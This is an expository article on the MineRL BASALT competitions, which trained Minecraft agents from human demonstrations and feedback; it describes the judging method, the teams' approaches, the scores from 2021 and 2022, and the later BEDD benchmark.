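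In the proposal, the organisers acknowledged that repeating the judging with different raters would not produce exactly the same answers, but they expected similar overall results. To reduce noise, they relied on the example videos and a large number of matches. This was enough to separate the best three teams from the rest, but not to rank those three with confidence. A second round of judging might have put them in a different order, according to the retrospective.

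Raters may also care about the wrong things. Shah and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem for a contest, since teams knew that they had to satisfy the raters and not the organisers, but they agreed that it would matter in real applications. A rater's choice, like a reward function, is therefore only an approximation of what people want. The raters saw what was on the agent's screen, so if an agent knocked a hole in a house and turned away, they could have missed it. The organisers also asked raters about particular features of each attempt so that teams could find out why an agent had lost, but conceded that raters might have reasons that no question covered.

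The ratings also only measure how an agent did relative to the others the raters compared. An agent with an average rating may have completed the task in most of its attempts or in none, and a score from 2021 can't be compared directly with one from a later contest. The retrospective discusses this problem, but the proposal does not. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues later built a benchmark from the first two contests.

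The teams' biggest problem was probably that they could not measure their progress automatically. Shah had counted this as an advantage, because it makes tuning an agent against the true goal much harder. A developer can still watch two versions play and keep the better one, but cannot compare hundreds of settings overnight. The retrospective lists the lack of automatic measurement among the likely reasons BASALT received 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for that year's Diamond contest. Another likely reason is that even the supposedly easy cave task was hard, so teams could not quickly see whether a change had helped.

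The proposal does offer a partial substitute. Teams could first test a method on a Diamond task such as Treechop, where the reward is known, and have a program play the part of the rater. If the two attempts earn rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the program prefers the first with this probability:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{kR_1}}{e^{kR_1} + e^{kR_2}}$$

The number $k$ sets how consistent the simulated rater is. If one attempt collects five logs and the other four, it picks the first 73 per cent of the time with $k = 1$, and over 99 per cent of the time with $k = 5$. A team can use the simulated rater to find errors in its code without hiring anyone, but not to find out whether the agent would build a waterfall that people like.

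## 2021: the first BASALT entries and how judges ranked them

Thirty-seven teams with 358 members took part in the first BASALT contest, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. Ten of them submitted an agent for every task. Shah and colleagues write that only about five teams used a method of their own, while the others adapted the organisers' behavioural clone. The table gives the final scores of the best four teams and the clone, with zero as the average on each task.

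| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Organisers' clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

The other six teams averaged between −0.10 and −0.49, and three of them scored below the clone. (The 2022 retrospective says that ten teams beat the baseline in 2021, but the 2021 results show seven.)

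KAIROS won only because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it scored about the same as the clone, and it came seventh out of ten in FindCave. The team obsidian came first in FindCave and second in the other three, so it would have won if the organisers had averaged ranks instead of scores.

Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the ratings. A gap between two agents is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 2 points or more. KAIROS led the waterfall task by at least 2.6 points. No two agents in FindCave were 2 points apart, and all the scores in the house task were within 0.3 points of each other, so there is no sign that any agent built better houses than the clone. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two average scores has an uncertainty of about 0.5, which is also the gap between third and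 fourth place. Shah and colleagues nevertheless call the gap between the top three teams and the rest large.

### KAIROS: labelled images and a script

KAIROS consisted of Goecks and three other researchers, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. The team first tried behavioural cloning, which gave poor results. They also tried adversarial imitation, which rewards an agent for fooling a discriminator, but it needed more computing than the contest allowed. They then wrote a script for each task and used machine learning to recognise the surroundings and walk around, which were hard to script.

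A script has to detect when to move to the next step, and the rules gave it little more than a 64-by-64-pixel image. The team therefore trained a classifier to recognise twelve kinds of scene, such as the inside of a cave, a mountain top, a group of animals or a flat area large enough for a small house. The images were too coarse for the classifier to locate individual objects, so it labelled each image as a whole.

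People labelled 81,888 frames from the contest's recordings by pressing a key for each scene they recognised. At one frame per second, this would take about 23 hours. More than half the labels were "none", and only 1.3 per cent were "inside a cave". A network trained on such data can do well by answering "none" most of the time, so the team chose classes for training with this probability:

$$P(x_i) = 1 - \frac{N_i}{M}$$

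$N_i$ is the number of labels in class $i$, and $M$ is the total number of labels. The 13 values have to be scaled down to add up to 1. After that, "inside a cave" makes up about 8 per cent of the training examples and "none" about 4 per cent.

The team trained a separate navigation policy for each task by behavioural cloning. Before training, they removed every action unrelated to movement from the recordings. The network then only had to learn how people walk through a landscape, which they do in almost every frame, without also learning to place water, which happens only once or twice.

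The agent also needed to remember where it had seen things, but the rules prohibited reading its position from the game. KAIROS estimated the position from the agent's own actions. A player walks at 4.317 metres per second, or 0.216 metres per frame, and moves faster when sprinting. The heading $\theta$ is the sum of all the sideways camera turns so far. Each frame of movement then changes the estimated position:

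$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\cos\theta_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + d\sin\theta_t$$

Here $d$ is the distance covered in one frame. Whenever the classifier recognised something useful, such as animals or water, the agent marked it on this map. The method assumes flat ground and cannot reliably detect when something blocks the agent. If the agent walks against a wall for five seconds, its position on the map will be wrong by about 22 metres.

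A hand-written state machine, a list of steps with rules for moving from one to the next, combined these parts. In each task, the agent wandered under the cloned policy's control until the classifier recognised the right scene, and then the script took over.

| Task | Scene that ends the search | What the script does next |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Inside a cave | Throws the snowball |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountain top | Stacks blocks for extra height, looks down, empties the bucket, walks away, turns round and throws the snowball |
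| Animal pen | Open space | Builds a pen, walks to the nearest animals on the map, holds out food, leads them back, leaves, turns round and throws the snowball |
| House | Open space | Builds a house, walks away, turns round and throws the snowball |

Another script got the agent out of the water when it was swimming. The agent built the pen and the house by repeating a person's recorded actions. This meant it didn't need to learn how to build, but it couldn't adapt the design to the style of the village, which the task required.

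The waterfall task suited this approach best, because a script empties the bucket every time and the organisers' behavioural-cloning agent hardly ever did. The pen task is harder to script because the agent has to find its way back using a map that becomes less accurate as it walks.

### How much the learned parts contributed

After the contest, Goecks and colleagues compared their agent with human players, a behavioural clone, and an "engineered" version of their agent that moved at random instead of using the cloned navigation policy. They used ten videos of each on every task, choosing the human videos at random from the contest's demonstrations. Seven judges made 268 comparisons. The table shows the TrueSkill ratings for how well each completed the task. The last column shows how often a judge would be expected to prefer the human player to KAIROS's agent, calculated with the usual TrueSkill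 settings and leaving out draws.

| Task | Clone | Random walking with scripts | KAIROS's agent | People | People preferred to KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 | 89% |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 37% |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 | 88% |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 99% |
| Average rating | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 | |

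These are the only published figures for the gap between people and a 2021 entry, because the official results include no human players. Shah and colleagues say only that the best agents succeeded far less often than people, even in FindCave. Goecks and colleagues give the average gap as 21.7 per cent, but that percentage means little because the zero point of a TrueSkill rating is arbitrary.

When judges directly compared KAIROS's agent with people at making waterfalls, they thought the agent did the task better 70 per cent of the time and faster 90 per cent of the time. These percentages probably come from only about ten comparisons, since the 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and several pairings. They are also weak evidence of how well a good player would do. Goecks and colleagues explain that the people in the recordings took longer to choose a spot and were not always able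 or willing to do the task as described.

The agent clearly did better than the clone overall, mostly because of the waterfall task. It led the version that walked at random by only 1.3 points, with an uncertainty of about 2, and the random version did better on the house task. It is therefore unclear whether the navigation policy learned from people helped.

Although Goecks and colleagues present the "engineered" version as a purely hand-designed agent, it still used the machine-learned image classifier. The study therefore does not show what the 81,888 labels added. The classifier was probably more important than the navigation policy, because the state machine could not act at the right time without detecting a cave or a mountain top.

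The judges also rated how human the agents looked. The clone scored lowest, with 20.1 points, compared with 26.9 for KAIROS's agent and 36.4 for people. It was nevertheless the only one of the three agents trained entirely on human play. Goecks and colleagues attributed its low score to its getting stuck in water and behind obstacles. KAIROS also won the official contest's prize for the most human-like agent, based on a separate round of comparisons.

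### obsidian: working out a reward from demonstrations

Divyansh Garg and Edmund Mills were the two members of team obsidian, and the only human data they used was the contest's demonstrations. They used inverse Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, which Garg had helped develop at Stanford.

Ordinary Q-learning works out values from a known reward, and IQ-Learn turns this around. It looks for values that make human behaviour the best choice, and these values imply a reward. Stanford AI Lab's *Learning to Imitate* explains that this reward is the value of an action minus the value of what comes next:

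$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$

The logarithm is the same smooth maximum as in SQIL. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the next situation is worth 10. An action valued at 10 then has an implied reward of 1, and one valued at 6 has an implied reward of −3. Training raises the implied reward for steps in the human recordings and lowers it for the agent's own steps. SQIL is similar but fixes the rewards at 1 and 0 in advance.

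Adversarial imitation, which KAIROS had given up on, also infers a reward from demonstrations. It trains a policy and a discriminator against each other, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn needs only one network when the agent chooses from a list of actions, because the values it learns determine both the reward and the policy.

Garg and Mills gave their agent an LSTM as a memory. This helped it swim, which requires repeating the same action many times in a row. It also helped the agent stay near a waterfall it had just made and end the attempt there, instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues write that this often decided whether the agent succeeded. The organisers had suggested adding a memory for this reason.

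The team used nearly the same method for all four tasks. It changed the list of actions, the inventory format, the training time and a few settings such as the length of the LSTM's training sequences. Other adjustments were small. For instance, the agent tended to stop too early, so the team let it end an attempt only when the network gave that action a high enough probability.

The agent's mistakes show what the demonstrations didn't teach it. Stanford HAI's *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022) says it once stacked fences into a skyscraper and once penned in a villager instead of an animal. According to Stanford AI Lab, it often left its pens partly open, and it would abandon a half-built house to start another. It was good at finding caves, which is consistent with its official score.

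Stanford HAI also reports that obsidian had three weeks to prepare, while KAIROS spent about five months writing code for the tasks. The two teams finished 0.06 points apart. IQ-Learn did about as well as a carefully engineered agent with a fraction of the work, but had no comparable success with waterfalls. Stanford AI Lab credits it with first place, which must mean first among the agents trained by imitation.

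### NotYourRL: a reward model that did not help

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, planned to train its agent on human comparisons as well as demonstrations. It followed *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, which had combined the two on nine Atari games. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one. Their choices are used to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people will find a behaviour, and the agent then trains on the predicted rewards.

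The model turns its predicted rewards for two clips into a probability of preferring the first, using the same formula as the organisers' simulated rater with $k = 1$. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the actual choices. With predicted rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the loss is 0.31 if the first clip is chosen and 1.31 if the second is, so a wrong prediction leads to a larger correction.

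The team ran out of time to collect comparisons from people and had a program make them by three rules:

- A clip of a person beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A later clip in an episode beats an earlier one, because most of the reward probably comes near the end.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team left out the reward model and submitted a network trained only by imitation, with the large-margin loss from DQfD.

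The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with the program's rules, not with people. A model can learn to tell a person's play from an agent's by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about pens or waterfalls. NotYourRL likewise suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task, and thought that real human judgements would probably have helped. The team did not test this, but it seems plausible, since a person comparing two similar attempts could prefer the one whose fence had no gap.

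So NotYourRL's result is not evidence against learning from human comparisons. The team's best score, for the animal pen, came from imitation with a reduced set of actions. The organisers still gave the team the prize for creative research, which rewarded the approach as well as the final agent.

### Four draws in every five comparisons

Shah and colleagues thank eight people by name for judging the final round. These judges could also call a comparison a draw, and did so in 80 per cent of cases, according to the 2022 retrospective. TrueSkill treats a draw as evidence that two agents are about equally good and moves their ratings closer together, which helps explain why most scores are so close to zero.

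So many draws also make judging inefficient. Suppose the judges made 3,000 comparisons, or 750 per task. They would have picked a winner in only 150 of those 750. The ten teams and the clone form 55 pairs, so each pair would have averaged fewer than three decisive verdicts per task.

A draw could mean that both agents succeeded or that both failed. In the house task, where nobody made much progress, it must usually have meant that both failed. KAIROS's own judges could answer "None" when neither agent did better. When they compared the clone with the randomly walking agent in FindCave, they chose the clone 22 per cent of the time, the other agent 33 per cent, and neither 44 per cent.

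The draw rate fell to between 27 and 44 per cent in the 2022 contest. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges, and they acknowledge that this may explain the difference. The 2021 judges may have been more willing to call a draw.

The organisers did not publish how often two judges gave the same verdict on the same pair of videos, so we don't know how much of the noise in the ranking came from differences between judges and how much from agents that behaved alike. A high draw rate doesn't show that judges disagreed, because they may all have called the same comparisons draws.

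They also did not analyse how judges interpreted the task descriptions or weighed their parts. The results indirectly suggest that, in the waterfall task, completing the steps counted for more than playing skilfully. Agents were supposed to build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture, but few reliably built one at all. KAIROS's script did, and it won by a wide margin. The judges probably seldom had to compare two waterfalls for beauty. KAIROS's own judges also often preferred its agent to people, some of whom had not done what the description asked.

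KAIROS's lead over the clone was much larger in its own study than in the official contest. In the house task, it was 4 points in the study and 0.06 in the contest. The study and the contest rated different groups of agents, so their scores are not directly comparable. The judges also saw different videos. AIcrowd planned to show the official judges videos at normal resolution, whereas KAIROS enlarged the agent's 64-by-64-pixel images. Flaws in a building are harder to see at that resolution.

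One advantage of human judging was that the organisers needed few rules, because any method that satisfied the judges counted as progress. Teams asked hardly any questions about the rules, whereas in the Diamond contests the organisers had to keep explaining which methods they allowed.

### A partly scripted winner

The winning agent's decisive steps were hand-written, although the contest was meant to promote learning from human feedback. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues had hoped that scoring four tasks together would encourage general methods over task-specific code. KAIROS reused its classifier and map across tasks but wrote a separate script for each. The organisers averaged the scores, so an excellent script for one task was enough to win.

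KAIROS followed the rules, since the organisers had deliberately allowed hand-written code. It also relied on human data, training its classifier on tens of thousands of human labels. With 40 to 80 demonstrations per task and four days of computing, scripts guided by a learned classifier were competitive with the best learning methods. But for a fifth task, KAIROS would have needed a new script and perhaps new labels, while obsidian could have trained the same method on new demonstrations.

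The rules allowed ten hours of live human feedback during training, but none of the top teams used any. The contest therefore mainly compared ways of using demonstrations, and it provided almost no evidence about learning from human comparisons or corrections.

Shah and colleagues considered the outcome a success because the top three approaches were quite different and each did best on a different task. In their 2022 retrospective, the organisers were more critical of contests in general, writing that entrants can usually place high on the leaderboard without following a contest's intent. Strict rules can prevent this, but the Diamond contests had shown that enforcing them takes a lot of work.

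The organisers decided to keep allowing scripts and to offer more money for research. In 2021 they had offered $5,000 for first place and $500 for creative research, and only the 50 best submissions were eligible for either. For 2022, AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced $5,000 in research prizes, which teams could win without a top score. The organisers also invited negative results, such as evidence that human corrections do not help. NotYourRL's failed reward model would have suited these prizes. A partly scripted agent won again in 2022.

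## 2022: BASALT entries built on a pretrained Minecraft model

The second BASALT contest kept the four tasks but gave every team a much better starting point, OpenAI's VPT model, which had learned to play Minecraft by imitating online videos. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback* describes the aim as giving a large model general abilities, then having people steer it towards tasks that are hard to specify in a program. Researchers had done this mostly with language models, and the organisers believed theirs was the first contest to try it on agents that must make long series of decisions.

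### New controls and more demonstrations

In 2022 agents saw the same screen as a human player and used a mouse and keyboard. To craft a door, an agent had to open the crafting window and move the materials with the cursor. Agents no longer received a separate list of their items, so they had to look at the screen to tell whether their water bucket was full. They ended an attempt by pressing Escape instead of throwing a snowball.

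Teams got at least 40 times as many demonstrations as in 2021. Milani and colleagues count 13,128 recorded attempts, totalling 361 hours. (*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* says over 600 hours, but the dataset's 26 million frames come to 361 hours at 20 frames per second.) The organisers paid twenty contractors $20 an hour to record most of the attempts. Each task has between 85 and 97 hours of play, but houses take so long to build that there are only 778 attempts at building one, compared with 5,466 at finding a cave.

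Teams could still use up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, and they could still write behaviour by hand. According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, they could freely use VPT and the supplied recordings, but their own data and any other pretrained models had to fit into 30 MB. Those other models also had to be public by 1 July 2022 and could not have been trained on Minecraft.

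The prize money totaled $20,000. AIcrowd lists $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000 for the top three teams, $5,000 for research and $1,000 for helping other participants. Another $100,000 was available for an agent that reached human level on at least three of the four tasks, meaning judges preferred its attempts to human ones at least half the time.

Sixty-three teams with 446 members made 504 submissions, almost twice as many as in 2021. The organisers think this was partly because of a new introductory track, in which agents had to obtain a diamond and make a shovel from it. This task had a reward, and only an agent's best score in 20 episodes counted. One of the supplied VPT models already obtained a diamond in about 20 per cent of episodes, so it had about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one diamond in 20 episodes. Newcomers could therefore do well on most of the task without training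 a model.

### Judging by paid online workers

While the contest was open, the organisers graded one recording of each submission on each task from 1 to 5 to give teams a rough idea of where they stood. For the final ranking, they hired judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Judges needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99 per cent, and they had to pass a short quiz on Minecraft.

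As in 2021, judges compared pairs of videos and answered questions about details, but they also had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers used these explanations to help spot careless work. They threw out 417 answers and kept 3,049, from 65 judges. Milani and colleagues report a total cost of $14,849 and an average of about five minutes per comparison.

Judges called a draw in 28 per cent of comparisons for the cave, 31 per cent for the waterfall, and 44 per cent each for the pen and the house. The fall from 80 per cent in 2021 is probably partly due to the choice of players, as well as to better agents and new judges. In 2022 the organisers also rated two people and an agent that acted at random. A third of all possible pairs included at least one of these three, and it is usually easy to pick a winner in such pairs.

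The table shows the final scores of the five best teams, two teams that trained reward models on human comparisons, and the reference players. The organisers made their baseline, the VPT clone, by training VPT further on the recordings of each task with behavioural cloning.

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
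| Person 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| JustATry | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| TheRealMiners | −0.16 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| VPT clone | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
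| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

Most teams have scores below zero because the average includes the two people, both organisers with expert knowledge of the game. Eight of the eleven teams with published scores beat the VPT clone, although *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* says elsewhere that eleven did.

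No agent scored as high as either person on any task. The VPT clone scored about 1.0 points higher than random play and 2.6 points lower than the average of the two people. GoUp closed 60 per cent of the gap between the clone and the people on the waterfall task and 56 per cent on the house task, but only 28 per cent on the cave task and 18 per cent on the pen task.

### GoUp: learned detectors, VPT and scripts

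GoUp, a team from the Chinese games company NetEase, saw that in all four tasks the agent walks around until it finds a target, such as a cave or flat land, and then does something there. The team used machine learning for the search and mostly hand-written code for the rest, much as KAIROS had done when it won in 2021.

VPT's part was to move the agent around. The team fine-tuned it on the FindCave recordings, which consist mainly of people walking about and looking. Other networks recognised the targets, and the team labelled 25,750 images from the recordings to train them:

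- 10,000 images of caves and holes
- 4,000 images of animals
- 10,000 images for recognising flat ground, half of them showing it
- 1,750 images for recognising mountain tops, of which only 250 showed one

GoUp's animal detector, unlike KAIROS's 2021 classifier, gave the type and position of each animal. An agent needs both to walk up to a cow and lure it away. A state machine determined which component was in control.

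The scripts also checked their results. When the network detected flat ground, the agent moved around and compared the images before and after to check. If the ground wasn't flat, the agent dug away or added blocks, and if that failed, it looked for another site. To build a house, it ran separate scripts for the pillars, walls and doors, and used the screen image to work out which stage it had reached. It used a Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image, to keep facing the right way.

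These checks probably explain much of GoUp's lead on the house, where no other team scored above 0.04. In 2021, KAIROS had replayed a person's building actions. In such a replay, one wrong action may put every later block in the wrong place. GoUp's agent could check and correct its position.

GoUp had more trouble with the pen, perhaps because animals, unlike a building site, keep moving. In FindCave, the judges thought GoUp's agent searched reasonably well but was poor at finding caves, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was at fault. No one has compared GoUp's agent with a version that walks at random, so it is unclear how much VPT contributed to the win.

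### UniTeam: copying the most similar moment

UniTeam, from universities in Finland, Germany and India, used VPT without further training. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's agent, which searches the demonstrations for the moment most like its own situation and copies what the person did next.

To compare situations, the agent needs to describe them in numbers. VPT takes in the current frame and the 128 before it, which cover 6.4 seconds, and condenses them into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers from which it normally predicts an action. The team computed an embedding for each moment in a set of demonstrations and stored it with the person's action. During play, the agent computes its own embedding $z_t$ and picks the stored embedding $e_k$ that is closest to it:

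$$k = \arg\min_{i}\, \lVert z_t - e_i \rVert_1$$

The distance is the L1 distance, which is based on the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The agent then copies the recorded actions from moment $k$ onwards. After $j$ frames it compares its new embedding with the one at the same point in the recording, and it searches again if either of these conditions holds:

$$\lVert z_{t+j} - e_{k+j} \rVert_1 > 0.35 \qquad \text{or} \qquad j > 128$$

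If the agent is copying someone who walks across a meadow and a tree blocks its way, the recording continues across the grass while the agent's screen stays full of bark, so the distance soon passes 0.35. The new search may then find a recording of someone walking around a tree. This lets the agent recover from a failed action without having learned any rule about obstacles.

In all four tasks, searches triggered by the threshold reduced the average distance from 0.37 to between 0.16 and 0.18. Searches triggered by the time limit reduced it from about 0.22 to 0.15. The time limit therefore helps the agent find a better match before the old one has clearly failed. At the start of an episode, the agent has no past frames to compare, so it stands still for a second to collect some.

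UniTeam's agent copies one player for up to 6.4 seconds, whereas a behavior-cloned policy chooses an action at every frame and may switch between different players' habits. The copied stretch can include rare actions that a cloned policy might neglect, but the next stretch may come from a player at a different stage of the task. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) mapped the embeddings and found that they group mainly by how the scene looks. After the agent has emptied its bucket, its view of a hillside may therefore match that of a player who is still climbing with a full one.

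This matters least for finding a cave, which has hardly any stages, and UniTeam came first in that task. The team later measured how often its retrieval agent succeeded, using a classifier to detect caves on the screen. An attempt counted as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave within three minutes. The retrieval agent and three VPT clones of increasing size all used the same 100 recordings.

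| Agent | Success in the 2023 test | Success in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 40% | 43% |
| Small VPT clone | 15% | 28% |
| Medium VPT clone | 25% | 33% |
| Large VPT clone | 30% | 24% |

The second set of figures comes from *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024). The retrieval agent led in both sets, but the clones' results changed so much that their order is not reliable. The agent was also quicker to set up, as encoding the recordings took 32 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a clone took 108 to 212 minutes.

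The test was easier than the contest in one respect, because the team removed the Escape key, so the agents did not have to decide when to stop. It also used less than 2 per cent of the FindCave recordings. A clone might have gained more from the rest of the data than the retrieval agent would have, so the result mainly shows that retrieval works well when there are few demonstrations.

The exact rule for when the agent searches again made little difference. The 2024 version replaced the fixed threshold with one that depends on how much the distance has grown since the last search. When Malato and colleagues lowered this threshold and cut the time limit from 128 frames to 32, the agent still succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts.

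### Reward models trained on comparisons

Two teams set out to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of videos. The organisers had hoped for this approach, and NotYourRL had not managed it in 2021.

KAIROS, the 2021 winner, replaced its scripts with a new method called Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL). While the agent trained, people watched pairs of its attempts and chose the better attempt in each pair. The team turned VPT into a reward model by adding a small output layer and training it to predict these choices. The agent learned from the predicted rewards and the demonstrations at the same time.

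The demonstrations entered through IQ-Learn, obsidian's method of 2021, which raises the reward that the action values imply for human steps. PIQL adds a term that pulls the same values towards the reward model's prediction $\hat{r}$. In its usual form this term is:

$$\Big(\underbrace{Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')}_{\text{implied reward}} - \hat{r}(s,a)\Big)^2$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the action and the next situation both have a value of 10, the implied reward is $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. If the reward model predicts only 0.2, this term pushes the action's value down towards 9.2. If the action comes from a demonstration, the IQ-Learn term pushes the value up. Human choices can therefore correct the agent where imitation alone would teach it something people dislike. Two more terms kept the policy close to the demonstrations and stopped it from changing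 too much in one update.

KABasalt also planned to start with imitation and then train on a reward model. The team spent much of its effort connecting VPT to two standard libraries, one for imitation and one for reinforcement learning, whose interfaces did not fit the model. It was still developing its method when the contest ended.

KAIROS averaged −0.36 and KABasalt −0.38, against −0.32 for the VPT clone. The differences are too small to show that the comparisons hurt performance, but there is no sign that they helped. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* does not report how well either reward model predicted people's choices, or how either agent performed without its reward model. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the comparisons from the effects of the two teams' other changes.

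The contest's conditions probably limited how much comparisons could help. If a person needs a minute to compare two videos, ten hours of feedback produce 600 choices, or 150 per task, while the demonstrations contain 26 million labelled frames. KAIROS's videos also showed only what its own agent did during training, so if the agent never emptied its bucket, people couldn't show that they preferred waterfalls, however many pairs they watched.

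Reinforcement learning on a model as large as VPT also takes a lot of computation. OpenAI had used 80 graphics processors for six days to teach VPT to obtain diamonds, while BASALT teams had one older processor for four days to train for all four tasks. KAIROS and KABasalt showed that a team can use human comparisons with VPT, but they had too little computation to test fairly how much the comparisons help.

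The organisers valued the attempts more than the judges did. Their five advisers each awarded a $1,000 research prize, two to KABasalt, two to UniTeam and one to KAIROS. The organisers say KAIROS followed the intent of the contest even though this lowered its ranking.

### Where agents failed: the waterfall

A person doing the waterfall task climbs to a good spot, empties the bucket, walks away, turns round and presses Escape with the waterfall in view. The VPT clone could walk through the mountains, which the 2021 clone had often failed to do. But Ishida reports in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) that the VPT clone tended to empty its bucket at a random place and then keep exploring.

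Ishida, who led the third-placed team, voggite, explains that the clone could not identify which stage it had reached. It should climb before emptying the bucket and go down afterwards, but a close-up view of a slope looks much the same in both cases. The bucket on the screen looks different once it is empty, but this is a minor detail of the image. VPT's memory covers only the last 6.4 seconds, so by the time the agent has walked far enough for a good picture, it may have no record of having made a waterfall.

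Ishida therefore added a rule to voggite that made the agent turn 180 degrees, walk backwards for five seconds and end the attempt once it had used the bucket. In the building tasks, the first use of an item made the agent less likely to move and more likely to place blocks. He also changed the cloning loss to weight actions in inverse proportion to their frequency, so an action in 0.1 per cent of frames counted 500 times as much per frame as one in 50 per cent.

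With these changes, voggite made a waterfall in many of its attempts and came second in the task with a score of 0.43, compared with −0.23 for the clone. It is unclear how much the rule contributed, because voggite beat the clone by nearly as much in FindCave, where it had no such rule. The better training may explain most of the improvement. In the pen task, the rule brought no visible gain over the clone.

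GoUp avoided the problem by tracking the stage in its code. Its agent made waterfalls almost as often as the two people did, but Milani and colleagues found that judges rated it well below them on the location and the picture. A network trained on 250 images of mountain tops can find a high place but has not learned which views people find beautiful. GoUp scored 1.21 and the people about 2.2. So judges considered more than whether an agent emptied its bucket, although the 2021 results might have suggested otherwise.

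Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later compared several of these agents by whether they completed the task, in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. They write that no method before theirs had completed the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone, without classifiers or hand-written actions, and that UniTeam's agent, KAIROS's 2022 agent and the VPT clone all failed completely. They observe that such agents drift into situations unlike the demonstrations when a task has several steps.

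The other building tasks require even more memory. VPT's 6.4 seconds of memory cover about 8 per cent of an average human attempt at the waterfall, 5 per cent of one at the pen and less than 2 per cent of one at the house. Ishida saw the clone run around the village, dropping fences and building materials here and there. He suggests that it had learned from the online videos to explore but could not determine when to switch to building.

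VPT solved one of the main problems of 2021, since the organisers found that all the new agents could get around the landscape. The agents differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. A larger version of VPT might not have helped with this, because all three versions have the same short memory. Even in the cave task, which needs memory least, the largest clone beat the smaller ones in only one of UniTeam's two tests.

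## 2023 to 2026: BASALT as a research benchmark

In 2023 Milani and colleagues published BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which contains the 2022 contest's recordings of human play, videos of the agents and thousands of judges' answers. It was meant to let researchers rate a new agent without holding another contest, but few have used it that way. The largest recent test on the BASALT tasks used the recordings of human play but replaced the human judges with fixed success criteria, and most Minecraft researchers now use other benchmarks.

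### What BEDD contains

The demonstrations are the same 361 hours that teams had in 2022. Milani and colleagues count 95 per cent of them as successes, meaning only that the player ended the attempt by hand instead of dying or running out of time. The label is sometimes wrong. One FindCave recording counts as a success although the player pressed Escape within two seconds, probably by mistake. In 67 others, the player found a cave but kept exploring, so these do not count as successes. Milani and colleagues estimate that such cases make up less than 1 per cent of the data.

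The judgements, which are more unusual, come from the 3,049 comparisons in the 2022 contest between 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the VPT clone, an agent acting at random and two people. For each pair, the judge picked the better player and answered more detailed questions. In the waterfall task, the judge noted whether each player had made a waterfall and was looking at it at the end, then said who had chosen the better location, taken the better picture, moved more efficiently and seemed more human. In the house task, the questions covered damage to the village and how well the house matched the village's style. The dataset holds 27,905 such answers, about nine per comparison.

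### Rating a new agent

To rate a new agent, a researcher records it in eleven fixed test worlds for each task. A web platform then shows judges the new agent's videos next to those of the stored agents, choosing the pairs as in the 2022 contest. It calculates new TrueSkill ratings from both the old and new answers.

BEDD also sets rules, because earlier claims to have solved ObtainDiamond were often based on an easier version of the task. Agents may use only the screen image. Researchers may not modify the game, but they may simplify the actions if they do so for every method they compare. The final result must come from human judges.

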